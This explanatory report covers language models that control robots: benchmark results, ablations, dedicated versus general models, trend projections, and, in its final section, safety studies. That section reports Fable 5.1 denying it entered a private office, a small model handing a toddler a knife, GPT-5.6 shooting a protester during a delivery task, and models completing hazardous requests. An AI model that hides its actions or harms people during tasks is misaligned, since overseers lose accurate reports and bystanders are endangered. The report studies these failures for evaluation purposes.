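The robustness track includes images with noise, missing frames and a partly blocked lens. All four language models scored much lower under these conditions than on ordinary instruction-following tasks. Opus lost about 20 points, Gemini 26, Astra 32 and Sol 77. Sol fell from 95.5 to about 18, while Opus scored about 76.

A language model gets a new picture only between movements, so misreading one can send the whole next movement to the wrong place. But this can't explain why Sol did so much worse than Opus, since both used Agent2Act. Sol was probably worse at recognising objects in damaged images.

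Dedicated models also have trouble with disturbances. HiDream-O1-Embodied averaged only 69.2 when it took first place on the robustness track in September, according to 智东西's *智象推出具身世界模型HiDream-O1-Embodied，登顶RoboColiseum扰动适应子榜单* (2026). That track also includes changes to lighting and wording, so the figure doesn't show how HiDream performs with bad images alone.

AA-Robotics-Sim varies the room and lighting between scenes, but Artificial Analysis doesn't mention blocked lenses or missing frames. A model with Sol's weakness could therefore do well on the benchmark and fail on a robot with a dirty camera.

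### Removing parts of the control system

The researchers also ran Astra without some of the information that Agent2Act normally provides. They used ten tasks for most of these experiments and four arrangements of a block-fitting task for the experiment on history.

| Setup | Success | Effort | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks, full system | 90% | 16.7 decisions, 118.8 control steps | 32.5 minutes |
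| Without feedback on movement error | 80% | 35.6 decisions | 58.3 minutes |
| Without depth | 80% | 158.2 control steps | Under 32.5 minutes |
| Four block layouts, full system | 4 of 4 | 27.5 decisions | 64.7 minutes |
| Without history | 2 of 4 | 66.5 decisions | 131.8 minutes |

Movement error is the difference between where the hand should have gone and where it went. If the model sends the hand to a point above a block and the hand stops 1 cm short, feedback gives the model that error so it can correct it. Without feedback, the model has to infer the error from the next picture or from a failed grasp.

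If Astra tried each of the ten tasks once, the drop from 90% to 80% is one more failed task, which could easily be luck. The extra work is more convincing evidence, since Astra made more than twice as many decisions and took 79% longer, as one would expect if it had to find its errors by trial.

Without depth, the model also completed one fewer task in ten and used a third more control steps, yet the average attempt took less time. 机器之心 and 华尔街见闻 don't explain why, but the model may have saved time by not making depth queries. A developer who cares most about speed might leave depth out for easy tasks.

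History is the record of what the model has already tried. In both failures without history, Astra picked up the block and then kept repeating nearly the same placing movement. If a movement fails and the scene looks the same afterwards, a model without history receives almost the same input and is likely to make the same choice.

History probably did matter, because the repeated movements are the mistake that missing history should cause. But four attempts per setup is too few to be sure. If history made no difference and two of the eight attempts were going to fail anyway, both failures would land in the group without history about 21% of the time.

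In AA-Robotics-Sim, a practice note such as "the plate catches if it goes in from the left" would replace some of the history that a model loses before scoring. A model that saved only its final program might repeat some of its failed attempts in the scored scenes.

### The case that general models are overtaking dedicated ones

Several studies from September and October 2026 found that Astra beat dedicated models on their own benchmarks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with 50 attempts at each task (2,100 in total). Astra chose every target for the hands, and ordinary software converted the targets into joint movements. It received colour images but no depth measurements, and was limited to 100 calls per attempt.

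Astra had no training on the tasks but succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average, compared with 19.34% for DM0.5, the best of 40 dedicated models on the public leaderboard. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, used the same controls and succeeded in only 0.88% and 1.92% of attempts, respectively.

The lead also depended on the kind of task. RoboDojo averages five categories, with these success rates:

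| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Without the open-ended tasks, DM0.5 would have won by 23.7% to 20.4%.

The differences on single tasks were even larger. Astra solved equations with physical objects in 40% of attempts, and no dedicated model solved any. It arranged digits into the largest number in 60%, compared with 4.7% for the best dedicated model. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. It poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best dedicated model.

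Given the tube result, GPT-6.2 Astra's ten out of ten on the conveyor task in AA-Robotics-Sim doesn't show that it can insert things in general. Astra is a newer model and had five practice episodes, which may have helped a lot. The conveyor part may also fit more loosely than a tube in a rack.

Zhang and colleagues also showed Astra one successful demonstration of the task in a different layout, and its overall success rate went down across 340 matched cases. More information therefore does not always help, although practice in AA-Robotics-Sim is different because the model makes its own attempts and can test its conclusions.

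In *Astranomy* (2026), Yang, Khetan and Zhang of NVIDIA found a much clearer lead for Astra on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark with 120 tasks. According to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts when it produced the movements directly and 74.8% when it worked through Codex, which gave it tools and a continuing record. Both rates were higher than any dedicated model's in the comparison. With Codex, vague instructions reduced its success only slightly.

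*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reported a separate RoboLab test in which Astra scored 57.1%, or 69.2% with ten times the budget per attempt. The best dedicated model in the paper's table, FLUX 3 Action, scored 42.9%, and π0.5, a well-known VLA from Physical Intelligence, scored 28.0%. NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy scored 36.8%, so NVIDIA's report that Astra was ahead did not favor its own robot models.

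Some people in the industry expect this to continue. 未尽研究 reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, thinks GPT-7 could solve robot intelligence outright in 2027. Unitree would profit if he is right, because it sells the robots such a model would control.

### The case for dedicated models

The opposing view is that language models will remain poor at contact-rich manipulation. RoboColiseum's manipulation scores, Astra's failures with tubes and pouring, and dedicated models' existing abilities on real robots all support this view.

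In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for humanoids and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Its robot washed windows, spread peanut butter and inserted a key. The robot used only cameras, although Holson had thought the key and the peanut butter would need force sensors. A camera near the fingers can show the knife bending and the bread flattening, and the model learns from demonstrations what that should look like.

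Inserting a key is similar to plugging in a phone, which Astra couldn't do, but the tests differed. Physical Intelligence could practise for a known challenge and needed to succeed on video, while Astra had to plug in a phone it had never trained on. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards more general ability seems to take about ten times as much data.

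Success rates on real robots are rising too. 智东西's *榜单之外* (2026) reports that the best success rate for a dedicated model on Table30, a set of real-robot tasks, rose from just over 40% to nearly 70% in a year. 董 reports that AgiBot claims a 99.99% success rate on an electronics production line, but a production line suits a dedicated model very well because it repeats the same movements under nearly the same conditions.

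智东西 also describes the work of adapting such a model. In November, 15 teams had 48 hours to get the same open model to sort produce, pack cosmetics and clear a table with a real robot. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but these left out some objects, such as star fruit and green peppers, so teams had to record more by controlling the robot remotely. One team added over a hundred recordings and scored no better, because the recordings didn't match the test well enough. A language model that already recognises star fruit would not need extra recordings to identify it, though it might still handle the fruit badly.

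未尽研究 reports one investor's impression, not a survey, of opinion at IROS 2026, a major robotics conference. About a third of attendees expected language models to solve everything eventually. The largest group expected general and dedicated models to do different jobs, and the rest thought general models would never really master the physical world.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) provides some evidence for the middle position. It compared Astra alone with systems that combined Astra with a dedicated model or a body controller. The combined systems did better overall in several of the manipulation studies. In some successful attempts, Astra arranged the scene so that the dedicated model could do the next step. For example, a language model might turn a cup until its handle faces the robot and leave the grasp to a VLA.

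### How equal the comparisons are

None of these studies gives both kinds of model the same preparation, information and time.

RoboColiseum uses the same tasks and scoring for all models, but it also offers training data for those tasks, and its baseline dedicated models have trained on them, while the language models have not. The platform keeps training and test scenes separate, so the dedicated models can't succeed just by memorising the training scenes, but they have still learned what the tasks involve. They also kept their own control settings and didn't use Agent2Act.

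On RoboDojo, Astra had information that the dedicated models lacked. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a text describing each task and its scoring stages, and took the dedicated models' scores from the leaderboard without rerunning those models. The text didn't list the movements, but describing the stages could have helped Astra a lot on the open-ended tasks that put it ahead.

RoboLab comes closest to giving the models equal preparation. Developers can test a dedicated model there that was trained only on data from real robots, so neither it nor Astra needs to have practised in the simulator. NVIDIA also reports that dedicated models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, a test with real robots. But computing costs remain unequal, because Astra costs far more to run than a model small enough to fit on a robot.

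The difference in preparation explains much of the dispute. Astra has a large lead on RoboLab, where a dedicated model may be doing an unfamiliar task. Dedicated models lead on RoboColiseum's manipulation tasks, which they could train for. The RoboLab result matters more to someone who wants a robot to do many different things once, and the RoboColiseum result to a factory that needs one movement a million times. The factory would also need speed, so taking half an hour per task would rule out Astra even if it never failed.

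AA-Robotics-Sim can't settle the dispute because Artificial Analysis tested only language models in coding agent harnesses. Astra's 71.0 might be far above or far below what a dedicated humanoid model would score. The comparison would be most useful for laundry and the dishwasher, where results from a dedicated model or a human operator would help separate the language models' weaknesses from those of the simulated hands.

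Unlike the other comparisons, the benchmark can measure how well a language model does after a little practice. To include a dedicated model, Artificial Analysis could record a person controlling the simulated G1 remotely, train the model on the recordings and run it in the same ten scored scenes. Five recordings per task would roughly match the language models' five practice episodes, but dedicated models usually need hundreds. Testing with 5, 50 and 500 recordings would show how much data a dedicated model needs to beat Astra on each task.

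## RoboDojo-RC and the Robot Intelligence Index: real robots and the pace of progress

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on the easiest tier of RoboDojo-RC, a test in which language models control real two-armed robots. Robocurve, the company behind the test, then retired it. Astra completed only about one in ten of the hardest tasks.

Playground, which ranks robot policies across many benchmarks, thinks progress in robot control has suddenly become several times faster. Even if its figures are correct, they could be a poor guide to progress over the next year, because most of the recent rise comes from two models released eight days apart.

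### How RoboDojo-RC works

Jay Chooi and Aris Zhu founded Robocurve in 2026. Chooi had worked on AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute and Zhu on robots at Amazon, according to *Robocurve*, a profile by their investor, Y Combinator. Their free software, Inspect Robots, can connect more than 260 language models and 40 dedicated models to robots and logs what each one does. They also invite AI developers to have their models tested. In an early trial, Claude Fable 5 completed simple tasks with real robot arms and sometimes outperformed MolmoAct2, a dedicated model.

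RoboDojo-RC is Robocurve's version of RoboDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly beat the best dedicated model in simulation. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also includes real-robot tests, with six tasks for each of three two-armed robots and ten trials per task. Before each trial, the operator overlays a saved picture of the starting layout on the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people score the recordings separately, without knowing which policy they are watching. They give credit for completed steps as well as for finishing the task.

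The 18 real tasks differ from RoboDojo's simulated ones, so comparing a policy's two scores doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap. Chen and colleagues wanted the real tasks to add difficulties that simulators reproduce badly.

RoboDojo's official ranking gives a verified place only to developers who publish the model itself along with its code. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release their leading models, so Astra and Fable can't get a verified place, however well they perform. Outside testers like Robocurve are useful because they can still test these models.

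### Why 97% doesn't mean 97% success

RoboDojo-RC sorts its tasks into tiers by difficulty. In one task, Astra put the cap on a pen in only 60% of trials. If that task belongs to the easiest tier, the 97% almost certainly includes partial credit.

Suppose the tier has six equally weighted tasks, as many as the original RoboDojo has for each robot. Even if Astra never failed the other five, its average success rate would be:

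(5 × 100% + 60%) ÷ 6 = 93.3%

A plain success rate could reach 97% only if the tier had at least 12 tasks and Astra was perfect or nearly perfect on every task except pen-capping. With six tasks and partial credit, Astra could reach 97% by averaging 82 points on pen-capping and 100 on the other five. It would average 82 if its failed pen-capping trials earned 55 points each. A robot that picked up the pen and the cap but couldn't join them might plausibly earn about that much.

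This also exaggerates the contrast with the hardest tasks, because the one-in-ten figure counts only completed tasks, while the 97% includes partial credit.

Retiring a test makes sense once the best score is 97%, because a better model can add at most three points. But a success rate of 60% leaves a lot of room to improve, and someone who wants a robot to cap a pen would care more about the success rate. Robocurve could have kept the same tasks and counted only full completions.

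### How the Robot Intelligence Index works

Policies tested on different benchmarks are hard to compare. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few rankings that stay up to date. Researchers often test the policies available when they write their paper and never add newer ones.

Playground tries to get around this by combining results from many benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. The ratings work like those of chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of getting the higher score when both policies take the same benchmark:

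odds = 10^(difference in rating ÷ 400)

On 23 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051. π0, the Physical Intelligence VLA that led the index in October 2024, had about 1250. The difference is 801 points, so the odds are 10^(801 ÷ 400), or about 100 to 1.

| Lead in points | Odds of outscoring the rival | Chance of outscoring the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
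| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 801 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The formula multiplies odds along a chain of comparisons, so if A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A has 100-to-1 odds of beating C, even if A and C were never run on the same benchmark. This makes a combined index possible, but it assumes that skill at controlling robots is roughly a single ability. RoboDojo's simulated tasks suggest otherwise, since GPT-6 Astra was far ahead on open-ended tasks and far behind on precise ones. An index with more precision benchmarks could rank the same policies differently.

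π0 is also a weak opponent by now. In one part of NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, it succeeded in 27 of 420 attempts (6.4%), compared with 142 (33.8%) for its successor, π0.5. A model that succeeded 30% of the time would beat π0 there almost as reliably as one that succeeded 90% of the time. Playground describes the recent rise as a more than ninefold increase in "relative capabilities" in three months, but it is the odds of winning that rose ninefold. Astra doesn't do nine times as much as the best policy of August.

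### From five months to five weeks

Playground estimates that the leader's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September. Each doubling adds 120 points, so the leading rating went from gaining about 24 points a month to about 24 a week.

The rise since September was uneven, though. GPT-6.2 Astra has 317 points more than GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September. The record rose by only 36 of those points in the more than two months before Claude Fable 5.2. At that pace, the odds would double about every seven months, which is slower than the two-year trend. The other 281 points came between 9 and 17 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and then GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead and the odds rose fivefold.

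A curve with a five-week doubling time fits these points about as well as a nearly flat line followed by a jump, but the two give very different forecasts for 2027.

The jump seems real. Playground also tracks the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time, on five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025. This share rose from 17% to 25% in a year and then to 43% in three months. It doesn't depend on π0 or the rating formula, so it is better evidence of acceleration than the odds. On precision tasks, Playground found no measurable progress in the year to August, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds.

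In XDOF's test on real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, which also points to a large improvement. 量子位 reports that XDOF runs six identical workstations in parallel and can complete all 480 trials in a day, with people marking each failed grasp and collision. With that many trials, luck can't explain a doubling. XDOF expects models to reach the maximum score on this test soon, too.

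### Testing the projection

Playground calculates that Astra takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees for each of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks it completes. Playground projects that, if progress continues for a year at the pace since September, the best system will complete about nine in ten of these tasks, in about 3 minutes and for about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter.

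The lower cost comes entirely from failing less often:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If Astra succeeds once in ten attempts and each completed task costs $115, an attempt costs $11.50 and takes 3 minutes. The rest follows:

| | Now | In a year, at the two-year pace | In a year, at the pace since September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Attempts per completed task | 10 | 4 | 1.1 |
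| Cost per completed task | $115 | $46 | $12.78 |
| Time per completed task | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

This gives about $13, where Playground has $12. Rounding could explain the difference, since the current success rate may be slightly under 10%. The robot in the last column doesn't move or think any faster than today's, so even a model that never failed would take 3 minutes and cost $11.50.

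The formula also assumes that successful and failed attempts cost the same. If each failure costs $12 and a success costs $7, nine failures and one success still add up to $115, but at a 90% success rate a completed task would cost only about $8. If each failure costs $10 because the model gives up early, and a success costs $25, the total is also $115, but a completed task would cost about $26 at the same success rate. Playground's $12 therefore falls within a fairly wide range of possible costs.

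Reading $115 as a price is also a problem because a success rate of one in ten could mean that Astra completes every task occasionally, or that it always completes a few tasks and never the others. In the second case, a customer with one of the other tasks could pay for any number of attempts and never get it completed.

### What has to continue

The step from ratings to success rates is harder to check, but Playground's two projections imply a conversion rate. Going from 10% to 90% success raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. A year contains about 10.4 five-week doublings, so each doubling of the index odds would have to multiply the odds of success by about 1.5. The slower projection implies about 1.6.

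XDOF's results give nearly the same number. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the odds of success on its tasks rose 2.9-fold while the index odds doubled about 2.6 times, so the task odds rose about 1.5-fold for each doubling of the index odds. The conversion looks reasonable, though this is only one pair of models, and the agreement means less if Playground uses XDOF's results in the index.

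The weak assumption is that the rating will keep rising by 24 points a week. At that rate it would gain about 1,250 points in a year, one and a half times the gap between π0 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers would need gains equal to between four and five of November's 281-point jumps.

Progress on the hardest tasks would also have to be as fast as it has been on easier ones. It might be slower if the hardest tasks require something the current setup lacks, such as a sense of touch or reactions faster than a language model can produce. The success rate could then stall at, say, 40% while the index kept rising because of other tasks.

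Measuring such progress would require new benchmarks too. On this trend, the leader's odds against π0 would reach about 140,000 to 1 in a year, and no one could run enough tests to distinguish those odds from 10,000 to 1. Playground would have to rely on comparing recent leaders with each other, using tasks they still fail.

The cost per attempt could rise or fall. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, and if that continues, the projected $12 is too high. Longer reasoning or more frequent checking would raise the cost. Dedicated models are already much cheaper to run. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) advertises Dream-1, a dedicated model for two-armed robots, from $3 an hour. At that price, three minutes would cost 15 cents, about one seventy-seventh of the cost of an attempt with Astra. Where failure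 does no harm, Dream-1 could fail far more often than Astra and still be cheaper.

Playground sells evaluations of robot models, and developers have more reason to buy one if the ranking changes every few weeks, so I would be careful with its headline. However, Playground also publishes the slower projection and the unflattering figures on cost and time. I would give more weight to the slower projection until a few more releases are out, because it is based on two years of results.

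### Did the labs train their models for robots?

Language models that are better at coding also tend to be better at robotics, as one would expect, since they control robots by writing code. Playground compared 21 models' index ratings with their results on 13 coding benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rankings were identical.

The newest leaders are much better with robots than this relationship predicts. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 models released before October and measured how far later ones were above it. It then did the same with a trend that also includes general ability, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

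| Model | Points above the coding trend | Points above the trend for coding and general ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 382 | 362 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 237 | 198 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 190 | 186 |

The earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the coding trend, depending on the benchmark. Astra is 382 points above the trend, which makes its odds nine times what its coding ability would predict. Sol's figure is less certain because Sol has a rating from only one robot benchmark.

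Playground suspects that the labs have started to fine-tune their models for robots, but it acknowledges that the cause can't be identified from public results. Wang Qian, the founder of the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, argues that skill of this kind comes from robot data. His company develops dedicated models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but there is a good case for it. If a model suddenly gets much better at handling objects, which is hard to learn from text and code, while its programming improves only a little, the obvious explanation is that it was trained on robot data.

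Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, is at the 84th percentile in coding, up from its predecessor's 64th, but it gained only 70 points in the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained 317 points over GPT-6 Astra, while its coding rose from the 79th to the 86th percentile. Google's improvement in coding was evidently not enough to produce a gain as large as OpenAI's.

Others think that the skill transfers from general abilities. Their best evidence is that older models' robot skill followed their coding skill fairly closely, which can be explained without special training. Playground also may not have controlled for the abilities that transfer. Williams describes GPT-6 Astra's 3D modelling as a jump in spatial reasoning, which neither coding tests nor the Intelligence Index measures well. Training a model to use a computer could also help, since clicking on a small button and grasping a block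 both require finding an exact position in an image.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra presents it as a model for professional work, coding and computer use, and has no section on robotics. This is only weak evidence that Astra wasn't trained on robot data, because companies often don't disclose what they train on. 量子位 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly celebrated Astra's results on XDOF's robots, so the company is at least paying attention to how the model performs on robots.

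The two sides may also mean different things by robot training. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. A lab could apply the second step to a language model that writes code, rewarding the model whenever a simulated robot completes a task. That training would be aimed at robots but wouldn't need any recordings from real ones. Playground would then be right about the cause, and Wang would be wrong if he means data from real robots.

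### What would settle it

The simplest evidence would be a statement from OpenAI and Anthropic on whether their training included robot tasks or recordings. A lab could also train two copies of the same model, one with robot data and one without, and test both on the same arms. Only the labs can run this experiment at the scale of Astra.

Outsiders could test the models on unfamiliar robots, such as an arm with an arrangement of joints that no one has built or simulated. If a lab trained its model on common two-fingered arms, the model should lose much of its advantage on such a robot. General spatial ability should carry over better. Astra's first place in Artificial Analysis's humanoid ranking doesn't show which of the two explains its advantage, because a lab could have trained on a simulated G1 just as easily as on an arm. The interface would have to stay the same throughout the tests,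 since Berman and colleagues found that small changes to it can matter a great deal.

Playground could also add tests of spatial reasoning and computer use to its analysis. If this removed most of Astra's 382 extra points, transfer would be the better explanation. If Gemini 4 Carbon matched Astra on those tests but still trailed it on robots, robot training would become a much more likely explanation.

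The answer affects whether the five-week doubling time is likely to last. If the labs only began training for robots this autumn, November's jump may include easy gains that they can make only once, and progress could slow again. But if they have done very little robot training so far, several more jumps like it could follow.

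## Safety tests of language models that control robots

The benchmarks described so far mostly measure whether the robot completes its task. A robot could carry a box to the right shelf but knock someone over on the way. It could also break a plate and report that everything went well. Between September and December 2026, three groups tested how language models behave when the robot they control could do harm, and one of them also checked whether the models told the truth afterwards.

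Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. The harm can come from a harmful request or from a harmless one with a high risk of accidents. A robot will probably receive both kinds, such as a request to hurt somebody and a request for kitchen help from a person who hasn't noticed the child next to the stove.

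### The same situations in text and on a robot

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. Each situation had a text version, in which the model only read about the situation, and a robot version, in which it controlled a simulated robot.

In AA-Robotics-Sim, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the text versions of the tests, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated humanoid robot. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations (95% Wilson interval about 22% to 40%). Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 (52% to 71%), although it knew or suspected that it had been inside.

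Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that text-only tests can greatly overestimate how safely a model will behave in a robot. Their explanation is that the models often fail to understand their surroundings. A written description states the important facts, using words like "toddler" and "knife". A model controlling a robot has to find those facts in camera images, possibly taken at different moments. It has to recognise that the object in the gripper is a knife and the small person across the room is a toddler, and connect the two before it hands anything over.

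If a model managed each of these three steps 90% of the time, and always kept the knife away from the toddler when it managed all three, it would still hand over the knife in about 27% of attempts (1 − 0.9³). These numbers are invented to illustrate how a model with good judgement can be dangerous if it sees only fairly well.

Another possible explanation is that controlling a robot takes so much looking, calculating and correcting that the model fails to account for who is nearby while it positions the gripper. The model may also take less care because it detects that the toddler is simulated. To test whether poor perception is the cause, researchers could give the model a written list of everything in view, which a simulator can supply without errors, and leave the rest of the task unchanged. If the model then stopped bringing the knife, poor perception would be the likely cause, although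 the list might also prompt the model to be more careful.

The knife result also matters because it came from a small model. Small models usually respond faster and cost less, which makes them attractive for robots. A developer who tests only the strongest model could therefore leave untested the one that ends up in people's homes.

### Denying what the robot did

Poor perception explains the office result less well, because in those 62 simulations Fable knew or suspected where it had been and denied having been there. Poor perception could still explain why a robot enters the wrong room.

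The figure combines lies, in which the model knows it entered the office and denies it, with flat denials by a model that only suspects it did. The second kind is also misleading, because the model should admit that it isn't sure. A map or a better camera could remove the doubt, but a model inclined to deny its mistakes would then lie instead.

A false report can do more damage than the original mistake. Someone who is wrongly told that the robot stayed out of the office will probably let it carry on as before, when they could have checked whether it moved anything and changed its instructions.

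### How often this would happen in real homes

Bhamidipaty and colleagues warn that their figures aren't real-world rates, because they designed the experiments to bring out failures. The 30% describes Haiku in one situation. An estimate for real homes would also need the frequency of such situations:

incidents = number of requests × share of requests that lead to the situation × failure rate in the situation

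A company with 10,000 robots that each receive 20 requests a day would handle 200,000 requests a day. If one request in a thousand led to a situation like the one with the toddler, a 30% failure rate would mean 60 incidents a day. If one in a million did, there would be an incident about every 17 days. Nobody knows which of these request rates is closer to the truth, and running more simulations of the same scene wouldn't tell us.

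There are also few household robots to observe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that forecasts of their arrival have repeatedly been too early. In 1983, TIME quoted a financial analyst who expected personal robots to start selling in significant numbers about a decade later. The researchers think the evidence for such forecasts is stronger now, partly because general-purpose models have been unexpectedly good at controlling robots.

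### RoboHarm: requests a robot should refuse

On 18 September 2026, Robocurve, the company behind RoboDojo-RC, published RoboHarm, a test of how models respond to hazardous requests. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the dedicated model MolmoAct2 each controlled two real robot arms. Each model received five requests 20 times each, for a total of 300 trials across the three models. The requests involved a pressurised container, an electrical appliance, a battery, household chemicals and violence towards a doll.

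Leong (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that the researchers made their requests in plain language, without jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). But some requests didn't mention the danger, so the model had to infer it from the objects in front of it.

Only 22 of the 300 trials ended in an explicit refusal on safety grounds, according to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*. Fable accounted for 20 of them, all in response to the request involving the doll. The trials ended as follows:

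| Policy | Refused for safety | Refused for another reason | Neither refused nor completed | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 | 37 | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 0 | 46 | 34 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 6 |

Astra therefore attempted 97% of its trials. Leong gives that figure for the AI controllers in general, but Fable attempted only 80%.

### Refusing, failing and complying

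MolmoAct2 completed the fewest hazardous tasks, but this doesn't make it the safest of the three models. It outputs only movements, so it can't refuse in words. Popular AI attributes much of its low total to being unable to do what the researchers asked. With better control of the arms, it might have completed far more tasks.

The same applies, less dramatically, to the language models. The share of hazardous requests a model completes is the product of two numbers:

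share completed = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

Astra attempted 97% of its trials and finished 62% of those, so it completed 60% overall. Fable attempted 80% and finished 42.5% of those, so it completed 34%. Safety training should mainly lower the share of trials a model attempts, while better robot skills raise the share of attempts it finishes. If both models learned to finish 95% of the trials they attempted and refused no more often than before, Astra would complete 92 of its 100 trials and Fable 76.

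A robot's clumsiness is a poor safeguard even now, because a robot that drops a dangerous object halfway through a task can still hurt someone. Playground also reports recent gains on precision tasks, which suggest that the clumsiness is disappearing.

The results for each kind of hazard show where Fable's caution stopped:

| Hazard | Astra completed, out of 20 | Fable completed, out of 20 | Fable refused, out of 20 |
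|---|---|---|---|
| Violence towards a doll | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Battery | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Pressurised container | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Household chemicals | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Electrical appliance | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Fable refused the violent request every time and attempted all the others. In the trials without the doll, Astra completed 43 of 80 and Fable completed 34. Fable attempted all of these trials, so its lower number can't be due to caution. It was probably worse at handling the objects.

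Fable's overall refusal rate of 20% depends heavily on which hazards Robocurve chose. If two of the five requests had involved obvious violence, the rate might have been 40%, and if none had, it might have been zero. Repeating a request 20 times is enough to show that a model responds to it consistently. But the test has only five scenes, with one wording for each, so it is a small sample of the dangerous things people could ask for.

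The doll request is also hard to interpret, because stabbing a doll hurts nobody. A model could reasonably refuse because it mistook the doll for a baby or because the request looked like a rehearsal for real violence, but a model that complied may have recognised a toy. The other four requests are arguably better tests of whether a model detects physical danger, though Popular AI cautions that the surviving records don't fully establish whether every appliance had power or what every container held. RoboHarm shows what the models would attempt, but it doesn't measure how many fires or injuries they would have caused.

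All five requests were hazardous, so the test can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A robot that refused everything would get a perfect safety score even though it would be useless. The scene with the doll also contained bread and a knife, so Robocurve could have asked the robot to cut the bread. If Fable had agreed, its 20 refusals would be better evidence that it could tell hazardous requests from harmless ones. If it had refused, it might have been reacting only to the knife.

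### Violence that nobody asked for

A model can also choose to do harm while carrying out an ordinary request. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested five language models controlling a simulated delivery robot whose tools included a gun. Their only task was to deliver a package. In one scene, an aggressive protester blocked the entrance to a warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs.

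Some people would defend shooting an attacker to save the victim, though few would want a delivery robot to make that decision. Shooting a protester who is in the way is much harder to defend. Poor perception doesn't seem to explain either result, since both scenes were about how to treat a person the robot had encountered. At most, GPT-5.6 may have misjudged how dangerous the protester was.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. If each had 30 runs in a scene, a true shooting rate of up to about 11% would still be compatible with that result. Encouragingly, though, two of the three are also the highest-scoring models in AA-Robotics-Sim, so skill with a robot doesn't have to come with worse conduct.

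The new models may still have the problems seen in RoboHarm. Robocurve tested older versions of Astra and Fable, and a gun is about as obvious a danger as the knife in the doll scene, where even Fable 5.1 always refused. Rerunning RoboHarm with the new versions would show whether they also notice less obvious hazards.

### Would better perception make robots safer?

Some of the harm in these studies should disappear as models get better at understanding what they see. The Claude models already made good choices when they read about a situation, so a robot that reliably recognised a knife and a toddler would probably keep them apart. Developers might not have to wait for better models, because tools that identify and track objects, like those in K1, could warn the model whenever a child comes within reach.

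This argument works for accidents but less well for RoboHarm, because a model that completes a task must have located the objects involved. When Astra completed the task with the electrical appliance, it had evidently located everything it needed, so it either failed to identify the danger or continued despite it.

The chemicals are a less clear case because a robot can pour from two containers without reading the labels. A model that had sharper vision or routinely checked labels might have refused. Robocurve could test this by asking the model to describe the objects before it starts. If the model named the contents correctly and still went ahead, poor vision would not explain why it didn't refuse.

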